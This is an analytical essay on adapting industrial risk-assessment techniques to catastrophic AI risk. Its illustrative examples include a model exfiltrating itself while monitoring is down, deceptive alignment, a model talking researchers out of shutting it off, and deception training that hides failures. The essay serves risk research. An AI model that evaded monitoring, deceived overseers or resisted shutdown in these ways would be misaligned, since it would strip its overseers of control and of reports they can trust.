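So Koessler and Schuett rejected about half of the techniques because they were vague or redundant, not because they were wrong for catastrophic risks. Some of their judgements about redundancy are doubtful. They call the frequency-number diagram, which plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, a special case of the risk matrix. But the diagram distinguishes one death from a million, which the matrix for OpenAI's Codex could not. They also rejected the principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, saying it resembles a matrix, although an ordinary matrix doesn't include the cost of reducing a risk. And they rejected Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with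 random inputs, because it neglects unlikely events. Yet they chose cross-impact analysis, while conceding that most software for it uses Monte Carlo simulation and has the same weakness.

Koessler and Schuett rejected HAZOP and failure modes analysis for nearly the same reasons. Both are traditional hardware techniques that may be too simple for AI, and both overlap with fishbone diagrams and bow ties. In a HAZOP, a facilitator goes through a process part by part and prompts the group with guide words such as "no" and "less". For the human review of suspicious conversations, "no" could mean that nobody reads them and "less" that staff read only a few. Koessler and Schuett prefer the freedom of the fishbone method, which has no fixed words. But the fixed words are meant to make people consider departures from the plan that they would not have thought of, which seems useful with an unfamiliar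 technology.

Failure modes analysis is harder to defend. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to the training meant to align an AI system with human wishes. The failure is deceptive alignment, where the system only appears to share those wishes. The cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful actions nobody asked for. An extended version of the technique ranks failures, and the paper rates this one "catastrophic" in severity and "low but non-zero" in likelihood. The analysis clearly summarizes an existing worry, but it treats all of alignment training as one "component", so it never identifies parts that an engineer could inspect. The likelihood rating is also too vague, since "low but non-zero" could mean one in ten or one in a billion.

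Layers of protection analysis takes a single cause and a single consequence, and multiplies the chances that each safeguard in between will fail. Suppose that a company gets ten seriously dangerous requests a year, and that a filter, an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss one in ten. Then

$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

requests get through per year, or one every 100 years. But if whatever fools the filter always fools the monitor too, the company should expect one every ten years. The technique requires independent safeguards, so an assessor who wants to use it has to find out whether they are.

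### A fault tree in numbers

The most consequential rejections are fault trees and event trees, the core of risk assessment in nuclear power. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use them on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster (the "top event") and works back to its causes. AND gates join causes that must all occur, and OR gates join causes when any one of them is enough.

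Take an invented example, in which the top event is that a copy of a dangerous model ends up outside its developer's control within a year. There are two ways for this to happen. Either the model tries to copy itself out (A) while the monitoring is down (B), or a thief steals the model (C). Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model makes one attempt, the monitoring is down 20% of the time, and the chance of theft is 1%. If these are all independent, the probability of the top event is

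$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.2)(1 - 0.01) \approx 0.030$$

or about 3%.

Now suppose that the model can tell when the monitoring is down and tends to wait for it, so that the chance of B given A is 80%. The model is no likelier to try than before, and the monitoring is still down a fifth of the time. But the result is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.8)(1 - 0.01) \approx 0.089$$

or about 9%. The assessors could have got every individual probability right and still underestimated the risk by a factor of three.

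### Are the trees too simple?

Koessler and Schuett object that these trees reduce the sources of risk to binary events and linear chains, while the causes of an AI catastrophe would affect each other. The example only partly supports this objection. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 was a mistake, but the assessor can correct it by replacing 0.2 with 0.8, without redrawing the tree. It is harder to realise that the two events are connected and then find out how strongly.

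Events in an event tree can also have more than two outcomes. In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, Barrett and Baum (2017) draw a tree with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough might make superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) possible.

Feedback is a more serious problem, and here the objection is sound for competition between companies. If one company cuts its safety testing to release a model first, a rival may respond by cutting its own, which puts more pressure on the first. A tree has no branch that leads back to an earlier one, so an assessor would have to draw every round of the race separately. Causal maps can show the loop directly.

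It also applies to two of the ten techniques that made the list. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the fishbone method is arguably a special type of fault tree and that a bow tie contains both kinds of tree. They justify including them by their other advantages, such as the categories of causes in a fishbone and the safeguards in a bow tie, but list simplicity as a major limitation of both. A fishbone is in one respect simpler than the fault tree they rejected, because it has no gates. In the example above, it could show the model's attempt and the gap in monitoring as causes, but not that the first route needs both.

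Koessler and Schuett's evidence that traditional techniques suit complex systems badly is also a little one-sided, because one of the two works they cite is the STPA handbook. Nancy Leveson, who invented STPA as an alternative to such techniques, wrote the handbook with John Thomas. However, Koessler and Schuett object only to using fault and event trees "on their own" and say that variations may be very useful. Barrett and Baum both commented on a draft of the review.

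In Barrett and Baum's simplest tree for a takeover by a superintelligence, catastrophe requires that superintelligence is physically possible, someone builds it, it gains the power to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. It acts unsafely only if it has unsafe goals and nothing deters it. Barrett and Baum accepted that large parts of any such tree would have no data and wanted to fill the gaps with expert judgment. AI experts would advise on the shape of the tree, and specialists in technological forecasting would supply the numbers, since neither group is necessarily good at the other's job. They also wanted the forecasts to include intermediate steps that somebody could check.

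Barrett and Baum's more detailed tree, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), raises a deeper difficulty. It covers safety measures that developers build in from the start and measures they take while an AI is improving itself, but nobody knew whether one kind would be enough. If either kind is enough, the AI's goals become unsafe only when both fail, so the tree needs an AND gate. If both kinds are needed, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the tree needs an OR gate. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability.

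With failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and independence, an AND gate gives 2% and an OR gate gives

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$$

or 28%. Being wrong about the gate changes the answer 14-fold, much more than the hidden dependence did in the example of the copied model. Barrett and Baum didn't put numbers on their model, because they thought that doing it rigorously would take a lot more research. But the tree does at least make the disagreement visible. Two people who look at a fishbone with the same two causes on it may not notice that they disagree about whether one is enough.

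### Trees return in 2025

The fullest attempt to adapt fault trees to AI is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Probabilistic risk assessment is the general name for the method used in the Reactor Safety Study. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that fault trees can be insufficient for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also fail in ways that no diagram includes. They compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

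They still use the trees, but add other tools to address the weaknesses. To avoid missing branches, assessors work through a taxonomy of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and what parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider harm the system could cause by succeeding at something people don't want or failing at something people do want. Then they trace paths forward from the system to the harm, with tools such as event trees, and backward from the harm to the system, with tools such as fault trees.

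Conditional probabilities take care of dependence. The likelihood of a misuse scenario, for instance, is

$$P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

so that each step already takes the previous one into account. Test results can go straight into a step. If testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, the assessor can use that as partial evidence for the chance that a user would, after considering how far the test resembled real use. For clusters of related scenarios, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events whose arrows carry conditional probabilities such as the 0.8 in the example above.

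Assessors aren't expected to give precise answers. They place each scenario in one of nine bands of likelihood, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, and one of six levels of severity. Estimates of 3% and 9% both fall in the band from 1% to 10%, so the difference between them doesn't matter. But errors multiply along a chain of steps. If an assessor overestimates the likelihood of each of five steps by a factor of three, the final figure is 243 times too high. When assessors on a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate to avoid understating the risk.

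In principle, this answers much of the objection about simplicity. Wisakanto and colleagues put the method into a spreadsheet, an early version of which was in its first user tests when they published. They admit that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, that different teams may not reproduce them, and that people are bad at telling very low probabilities apart. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise, a drawback Koessler and Schuett also saw in STPA.

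Other researchers have also returned to the rejected techniques. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes probabilistic modelling as mapping accident scenarios with fault and event trees and then giving each step a probability. One of the two leading proposals that Jackson and colleagues compare uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. Koessler and Schuett had passed over these networks because cross-impact analysis can handle more complex interactions. They had a point, since two events in a cross-impact table can affect each other, while the arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop. But the networks let an assessor update every estimate when new test results come in, which is useful when a company releases several models a year.

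Of the review's decisions, leaving out fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks looks worst in hindsight, even though risk modelling for frontier AI is still at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this modelling "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries, and the 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper produced a long list of open questions, including how to validate a model of AI risk.

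### Do industrial methods fit AI at all?

A broader objection applies to the ten chosen techniques as much as to the rejected ones. Industries developed these methods for machines that people understand and that have broken down many times before, and neither is true of advanced AI.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) concludes that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. The essay is by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Engineers at a refinery can roughly tell whether a hazard has more than a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year, about the most that the industry routinely accepts from a single source. They have years or decades of failure records and detailed models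 of how the plant works, whereas AI companies have benchmarks.

Risk assessment can be useful even when there are no past catastrophes to study. When the Reactor Safety Study came out, none of the large water-cooled American power reactors it covered had melted down. Its method was useful because it broke an event without a record into smaller events that had one, such as a stuck valve. Failures inside an AI model mostly have no such record, for the reason that Wisakanto and colleagues give. But a company can measure how often its filter misses a dangerous request, how often its monitoring goes down and how long its staff take to respond. The industrial methods therefore suit the safeguards around a model better than the model itself, although the assessor still has to allow for a human or machine opponent that looks for gaps in those safeguards.

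Not understanding how a system might fail is a bigger obstacle than a lack of data. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical methods assume assessors can specify in advance how a system might fail. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see the failure to list possible catastrophes as the central limitation of current AI risk analysis. In the fault tree above, a third way for the model to get out, with a 10% chance, would raise the total from 3% to about 13%, and assessors couldn't tell from the original calculation that it was missing. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group invent detailed catastrophe scenarios while another independently estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. They accept that this cannot remove the uncertainty. Their proposal resembles a combination of scenario analysis and the Delphi technique, both of which are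 in the review.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) disputes that AI is so different, arguing that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment" once the assessor looks at the whole system, including the organisation that runs it. One of its examples is an algorithm that decided which patients should get extra care. The algorithm judged how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment, although people can be very ill and have had little spent on them. An ordinary review could have caught this without any theory of neural networks. That is a good argument for using the older methods on everyday AI systems, but because the program was narrow and had a fixed job, it is much weaker evidence about a general-purpose system that may do things its developers never thought of.

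The dispute is older than the review. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, later head of mission alignment at OpenAI, said that people who worry that AI could destroy humanity had rejected other fields' safety practices wholesale, and he called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made. One of those people replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, arguing that it was no mistake. Engineers of very reliable products start from a detailed specification of what the product should do and how much error is tolerable, and the post's author thinks that trying to write one for AGI is a waste of time. But the author also sees some truth in Achiam's remark, and thinks that this truth counts against OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI.

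Even the MIRI essay finds uses for the older ideas. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver may not discover until it is needed. If a company tests a model for deception and then trains it to pass the test, the model may learn to deceive without getting caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The essay also puts human extinction from AI on a risk matrix, using a likelihood of 5–10% from a survey of AI researchers. It compares this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would have quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The matrix doesn't make the survey's figure more reliable, but the figure could be a thousand times too high and still be over Compton's limit.

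Koessler and Schuett concede most of the objection in advance. They write that the ten techniques will "not be sufficient" to assess catastrophic risks from AI, that companies also need dangerous capability evaluations, and that researchers will have to develop more techniques specifically for AI. They claim only that companies should not skip the straightforward step of looking at what other industries do.

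That is convincing for techniques that take little time. A fishbone diagram or a bow tie needs no failure data, and the company loses little if it turns out to be useless. It is less convincing for techniques that produce a likelihood, including the strongly recommended risk matrix, because a guess looks more reliable once it is in a table. Koessler and Schuett warn that the techniques can give untrained users a false sense of security, and suggest that AGI companies hire experienced risk analysts.

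## Techniques for finding risks and estimating their likelihood

Six of the ten techniques help a company find risks and judge how likely they are. Four of them (scenario analysis, the fishbone method, risk taxonomies and causal mapping) don't require numerical estimates. The Delphi technique and cross-impact analysis ask experts for probabilities, so their usefulness depends on how accurate those probabilities are. Researchers have been checking old Delphi forecasts since the 1970s, and since 2025 a few teams have tried the technique on frontier AI.

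### Scenario analysis

In a scenario analysis, a company picks an issue and a few "driving forces", the events or trends that will do most to shape it. Staff combine the possible outcomes of those forces, write a story for each combination, and look for risks in the stories. Koessler and Schuett borrow an example about competition in the energy industry, where natural gas development may go well or badly and the government may direct the industry or leave it alone, which gives four scenarios.

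An AGI company could consider forces such as technical breakthroughs, the release of open-source models, and relations between the United States and China. Staff could also start from an emergency, such as a model leaking or escaping onto the internet, and work out what would happen next.

The scenarios depend on which forces the company picks. Two forces with two outcomes each give four scenarios, but ten give 1,024, so the company has to decide early which few matter, and there is no rule for deciding. There is also little evidence that scenarios made this way come true. Koessler and Schuett still recommend the technique as a way to prepare for several futures instead of only one. They suggest scenarios that look ahead anywhere from a few months to several years. The company can also compare events with a written scenario and treat repeated matches with the early part of a bad one as a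 warning.

### The fishbone method

The fishbone method works backward from a bad event to its causes. In the earlier analysis of the burst tyre, the burst is the head of the fish, and categories of causes, such as equipment and people, are the bones. When further questions stop producing useful answers, the assessors check the diagram for gaps and decide which causes matter most.

Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model that avoids being shut down during a test. The bones of a fishbone diagram for this example could be the model's dangerous capabilities, the researchers and the test procedure. One cause under the researchers might be that the model talks somebody out of switching it off. Manufacturers first used the method to improve product quality, with one bone for each step of production, and an AGI company could do the same with the steps of training and releasing a model.

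The tyre diagram works partly because mechanics know why tyres burst. If an assessor asks why a model would seek power, the second or third "why" is an open research question, so the assessor has to stop about where the diagram would have become informative. Koessler and Schuett similarly warn that the method sometimes only collects what people already know. A company that forgets a category also misses every cause in it. Koessler and Schuett still recommend the method because it is quick and easy to try.

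### Typologies and taxonomies

Koessler and Schuett distinguish typologies, which sort risks by abstract concepts, from taxonomies, which sort them by data, although many risk managers say "taxonomy" for both. A well-known aviation typology of human error separates unsafe acts by individuals from hidden weaknesses in the system around them. Biological laboratories use a taxonomy that groups viruses by their genome, structure and way of replicating. Because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe to collect data on, Koessler and Schuett recommend typologies for the catastrophes themselves and taxonomies for their sources.

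To build a risk typology or taxonomy, a company lists every risk already identified, sorts the list into categories that don't overlap and together cover everything, and looks for gaps. A team at Google DeepMind did this for accidents with misaligned AI. Their table has three columns for the technical cause: developers rewarded the wrong thing, the AI learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, or both. Its two rows are for the path to catastrophe, either an AI that seeks power or several AI systems interacting. The team found published scenarios for only four of the six cells. The two empty cells may be real dangers that nobody had described or combinations that make little sense. The table doesn't show which, but researchers can investigate those two combinations specifically.

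Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend typologies and taxonomies, even though these are never complete and take a lot of work (a Google DeepMind taxonomy of risks from language models has 23 authors). They advise companies to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risks and several taxonomies for each source of risk, and to review them all every three or six months.

Having two lists can even give a rough idea of how much is missing, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 20 risks and another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the risks there are, the total is

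$$15 \div 0.6 = 25$$

and since the teams have found 23 different risks between them, about two are missing. But this only works if the teams are independent. If both read the same papers, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

Many of the risk taxonomies published since 2023 draw on the same literature. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) started with 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers, and identified 13 categories of risk to whole societies or economies, along with 50 sources of such risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a review of reviews with its own database and taxonomy. Its list of source documents has grown to more than 60, including the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. AGI companies can now start from these lists, whereas in 2023 they had to start almost from nothing. But a literature review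 can only find risks that somebody has written about, and Uuk and colleagues name gaps in knowledge and the unpredictable course of AI development among the key sources of risk.

The nonprofit SaferAI has used taxonomies to deal with having too many scenarios. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined kinds of attack, such as ransomware, with an existing scale of attackers, from amateur hackers to the most capable states, and official lists of critical industries. They cut the combinations down to nine scenarios by favouring attacks that had been common in the past and dropping unrealistic ones, near-duplicates, and any where they expected AI to make little difference.

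These rules are reasonable for cybercrime, but the preference for common events would exclude all the catastrophes that Koessler and Schuett have in mind.

### Causal mapping

Unlike a list or a fishbone diagram, a causal map shows how risks affect each other. A group brainstorms events related to an issue, clusters the similar ones, and draws arrows from causes to effects. The group then looks for loops and for events with many arrows. In the industrial example, a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid, the group worried about missed deadlines, rising energy prices, and tenants who might not sign up. The arrows from all three led to higher project costs, one of the central concerns.

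Koessler and Schuett suggest mapping how dangerous capabilities depend on each other, so that a company knows which to test for first. Other researchers had already mapped the abilities that might lead to much more powerful AI. They found that a few, including memory and the ability to reason about things the system can't observe, contributed to many of the others and so would be good warning signs. Another map of AI regulation contains a loop in which ineffective rules reduce public support for new ones. Companies could also map the effects of outside audits, for example to decide whether auditors should publish their findings.

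What an ordinary causal map leaves out is strength. Take the race between two companies that cut their safety testing to keep up with each other. Suppose that one company cuts its testing by a week, and that each company then answers every cut by its rival with a cut of its own that is $g$ times as long. In the end they will together have cut

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

weeks. If $g$ is 0.5, that is two weeks. If $g$ is 0.9, it is ten weeks, and if $g$ is 1 or more, the cuts go on until there is no testing left. The map looks the same in all three cases, with one arrow in each direction.

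Quantitative versions of causal mapping exist, but few people use them. The ordinary version is cheap and fairly quick, although it needs a facilitator who can manage a group. Koessler and Schuett recommend it, preferably with software that lets people take part remotely and anonymously. They think this might allow experts from rival companies to work on the same map.

### The Delphi technique

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, developed the Delphi technique in the late 1940s. As in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. A facilitator runs further rounds until the experts agree or stop changing their answers, usually after two to four rounds. In one early industrial use, a panel estimated what share of cars would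 be electric in ten years.

Suppose an AGI company asks five experts how likely it is that its next model will be able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The median is 5%. The mean is 11.6%, and 8 of those 11.6 points come from the expert who said 40%. A company that had set its limit at 10% would go ahead if it used the median and stop if it used the mean.

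The next round depends on why that person said 40%. Here are three ways it could go, with the experts in the same order throughout:

| Round | Answers (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1, 2, 5, 10, 40 | 5 | 11.6 |
| Second round, if the fifth expert had misread the question | 1, 2, 5, 10, 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Second round, if the fifth expert had evidence the others lacked | 15, 10, 20, 25, 40 | 20 | 22 |
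| Second round, if everyone just drifts towards the middle | 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 5.6 |

The panel has learned something in the first two cases but not in the last, even though that is where the answers end up closest together and look the most convincing. Only the experts' reasons can distinguish these cases, so the facilitator has to pass them on along with the numbers. But sharing reasons can't supply evidence that nobody on the panel has, so if all five experts wrongly believe that the training data contain nothing useful about viruses, they will reassure each other.

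Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique for estimating the likelihood of key risks, especially before deployment. They suggest asking experts which dangerous capabilities a planned training run might produce and whether a release would provoke competitors. OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-4 by consulting professional forecasters, who predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure. In practice, outside experts need confidential information to give useful answers, and a full Delphi study can take months. A more basic problem is that experts are bad at forecasting unprecedented events, and Koessler and Schuett warn against taking the results at face value.

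### How accurate Delphi forecasts have been

The evidence for Delphi comes mostly from experiments. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies that compared it with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi beat simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win at least 12 of the 14 untied comparisons by chance less than 1% of the time. If it were no better than group discussion, it would win at least five of the six untied comparisons 11% of the time, so its advantage over discussion is much less certain.

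Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group. The experiments differed from a real Delphi, for instance in how expert the panellists were, and Rowe and Wright thought a properly run one might do better. Koessler and Schuett do not mention this finding, although they rejected one of the alternatives, the nominal group technique, because it was similar to techniques they had chosen. They had a good practical reason to prefer Delphi, since experts can take part remotely and anonymously, but accuracy is not a reason to prefer it.

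Koessler and Schuett knew of only one study of forecasts over decades, which looked at a 30-year forecast about the American mental health profession. For 14 of 18 scenarios, the panel was right about whether they would happen, and it dated those to within about one to five years. That is 78%, but with so few scenarios the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 91%. How impressive the result is also depends on how many scenarios came true. If 14 did, answering "yes" to everything would have scored as well.

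A second study was already available by the time of the review. *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) checked predictions that 50 professionals had made in 1987 about therapy for people with brain injuries and similar conditions. The panel was right about roughly 80% of 31 scenarios. Parente ran the original poll and also worked on the mental health study, so this apparent confirmation is not fully independent. Finley and Parente also report a significant bias towards false positives, meaning that the experts too often predicted things that did not happen. For an AGI company, this would be the safer kind of mistake when predicting a danger, but not when predicting whether a safeguard would be ready in time.

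Japan has the largest record of Delphi forecasts. Its government has run national Delphi surveys on science and technology since the early 1970s. For the ninth survey, NISTEP, the government's science policy institute, had twelve panels of experts grade each topic from the first five surveys as fully, partially or not realised. The *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% had come true at least in part, but most of these only partially. After twenty years, 28% of the first survey's topics had been fully realised, compared with 10% of the fifth's. These surveys are closer to AI forecasting than a poll of therapists is, and their record is worse. A company that has to decide whether a model is dangerous can't do much with a forecast that comes only partially true.

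In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to look back at their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the exercise.

Critics have also questioned the agreement that the rounds produce. In the 1970s, RAND itself published a critical analysis of the technique, which argued that what looks like consensus may be group suggestion, and that experts and laypeople often give much the same answers. In Japan, NISTEP compared the rounds of its tenth survey and found that repeating the questions narrowed the range of predicted dates for about half of the topics. For about a fifth, the expected date moved back by two or three years. Nobody can tell whether the narrower ranges were also more accurate until the dates have passed.

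### Expert panels on AI and cybercrime

SaferAI first tried expert elicitation on AI risk in a small pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wanted to connect a model's test scores to actual harm. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and picked five that had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a gang of cybercriminals with this model would succeed in making malware to attack a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the chance without AI at 25%.

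SaferAI invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Seven answered all the questions, and Murray and colleagues threw out two experts' answers because the two had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts met online for two hours in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to study it and write down an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

They put the gang's chance of success at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wider largely because the groups disagreed. One group thought many gangs have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought the model would add little, because a puzzle is a neat, isolated problem while making real malware is messy.

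On the easiest puzzle, one expert started at 75% and dropped to 30% after talking to two others who were at about 25%. This lowered the group's mean from 42% to 27% in five minutes. Because the expert's estimate changed so much, the discussion seems to have corrected a misunderstanding.

On the fourth puzzle, however, the members of each group moved closer together while the gap between the groups' means grew from 18 points to 25. The first group's answers went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, and the second group's went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. If there had been only one group, its members would have concluded from their final answers that they largely agreed. Five experts are too few to prove anything in general, but this is a clear example of why agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. In SaferAI's version of Delphi, facilitators encourage the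 experts to question each other and clear up ambiguities rather than aim for consensus.

For the larger study that followed in December 2025, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. Murray and colleagues calculated the risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into the network. Each expert estimated ten factors in all, at each of five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts gave their estimates twice, before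 and after a workshop.

The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Some experts also seemed to be better judges of their own uncertainty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should give wider ranges, and Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlation ranged from 0.08, which is almost none, to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attackers with no AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

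For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of human panels. The model played five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible figures. In the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of panel, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human panel's estimate of the added risk from AI was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

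In the models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This is not very surprising, since the team had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and present them as something for other experts to dispute. A reader who thinks the risk is lower can point to the factor they think is too high, which is hard to do with a rating like "moderate".

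The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, makes the same argument for numerical estimates. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, someone has to explain why. So far there is little data to check such predictions against. The paper aims to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but its method has been tested in detail only on cyberattacks, which are the easiest of these to count. The paper excludes harms that build up gradually through society, such as disruption to jobs.

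### AI models as panellists

Months of expert time are a serious obstacle for companies that release several models a year. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the whole panel, including the facilitator, with language models and checked the results more thoroughly than SaferAI had. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study.

The models were first tested on questions with known answers. A panel was given the scores of all but one AI system on a hacking benchmark and had to predict the missing score. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when using the mean of the other systems' scores. The panellists were overconfident, and their stated ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

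Lorenz and Fritz repeated the SaferAI studies. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human groups by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This agreement counts in the AI panel's favor only if that human group was right. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human group. In the ransomware study, its estimates of how many attackers and attacks AI would add were also higher than GPT-5.1's, so the low estimates that SaferAI got from its simulated experts may be specific to the model it used.

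The most useful result came from a disagreement over the size of ransom payments, which both AI panels put far lower than the humans did. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about victims who pay, but four of the five panellists in each AI panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They could find the mistake because the models had written out their reasoning, and they could fix it without asking nine people to come back.

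An AI panel is much less diverse than it looks. Different personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by 0.5 after they had seen each other's answers. The same persona played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 at the end. The five personas therefore ended up almost unanimous, on a figure that depended more on which company's model the researchers had picked than on the persona. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the differences between models are better guides to uncertainty than the final spread. The SaferAI pilot suggests that the first-round spread is also the better guide for human panels.

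### Cross-impact analysis

Delphi panels usually estimate one event at a time. In a cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is, and then how likely it would be if each of the other events happened. Software checks the answers for consistency and uses them to generate scenarios. Analysts can also change one estimate to see which events most influence the rest. In the industrial example, a matrix of the technologies needed for humanoid robots showed that advances in some were much more closely linked than advances in others.

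The consistency check is simple for two events. Let $A$ be that a rival releases a much more capable model this year, and $B$ that the company shortens its own safety testing. An expert says that $P(A) = 0.4$ and $P(B) = 0.3$, and that if the rival does release its model, the chance of shorter testing is 0.8. These can't all be right. The two events would then happen together with a probability of

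$$0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

so $B$ must have a probability of at least 0.32, and the expert said 0.3. The highest possible answer is $0.3 \div 0.4 = 0.75$.

Suppose the expert changes the 0.8 to 0.6. Then

$$0.3 = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

which gives $P(B \mid \text{not } A) = 0.1$. The numbers are now consistent, and they also say something that the expert may not have noticed: the company is six times as likely to shorten its testing if the rival releases its model. If that seems too strong, the expert has to change something else. The check shows that there is a mistake but not which number is wrong, and a set of numbers can pass it and still be wrong throughout.

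The number of estimates grows quickly with the number of events. For ten events, each expert must give 10 basic estimates and 90 conditional ones. Even those aren't enough to calculate the chance of three events happening together. If three events each have a 50% chance, and knowing whether one happens tells you nothing about whether either of the others does, the chance of all three can still be anything from 0 to 25%. This matters because a catastrophe may well require several things to go wrong at once.

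Koessler and Schuett suggest using cross-impact analysis to study competition over the next few years, including events such as new models, funding rounds and new companies. A company could then test how its decision to release a model would affect the other events. They cite a 2023 study that used the technique on the future of AI as a whole and arrived at four groups of scenarios. In one, AI advances slowly among isolated, protectionist countries. In another, power moves from governments to the leading AI companies. In the third, many weaker systems spread through the economy, and in the fourth, AI progresses fast under central control in a country outside the West. Each group comes with different risks, so the study also works as a scenario analysis, and its choice of scenarios is better justified than one made by brainstorming.

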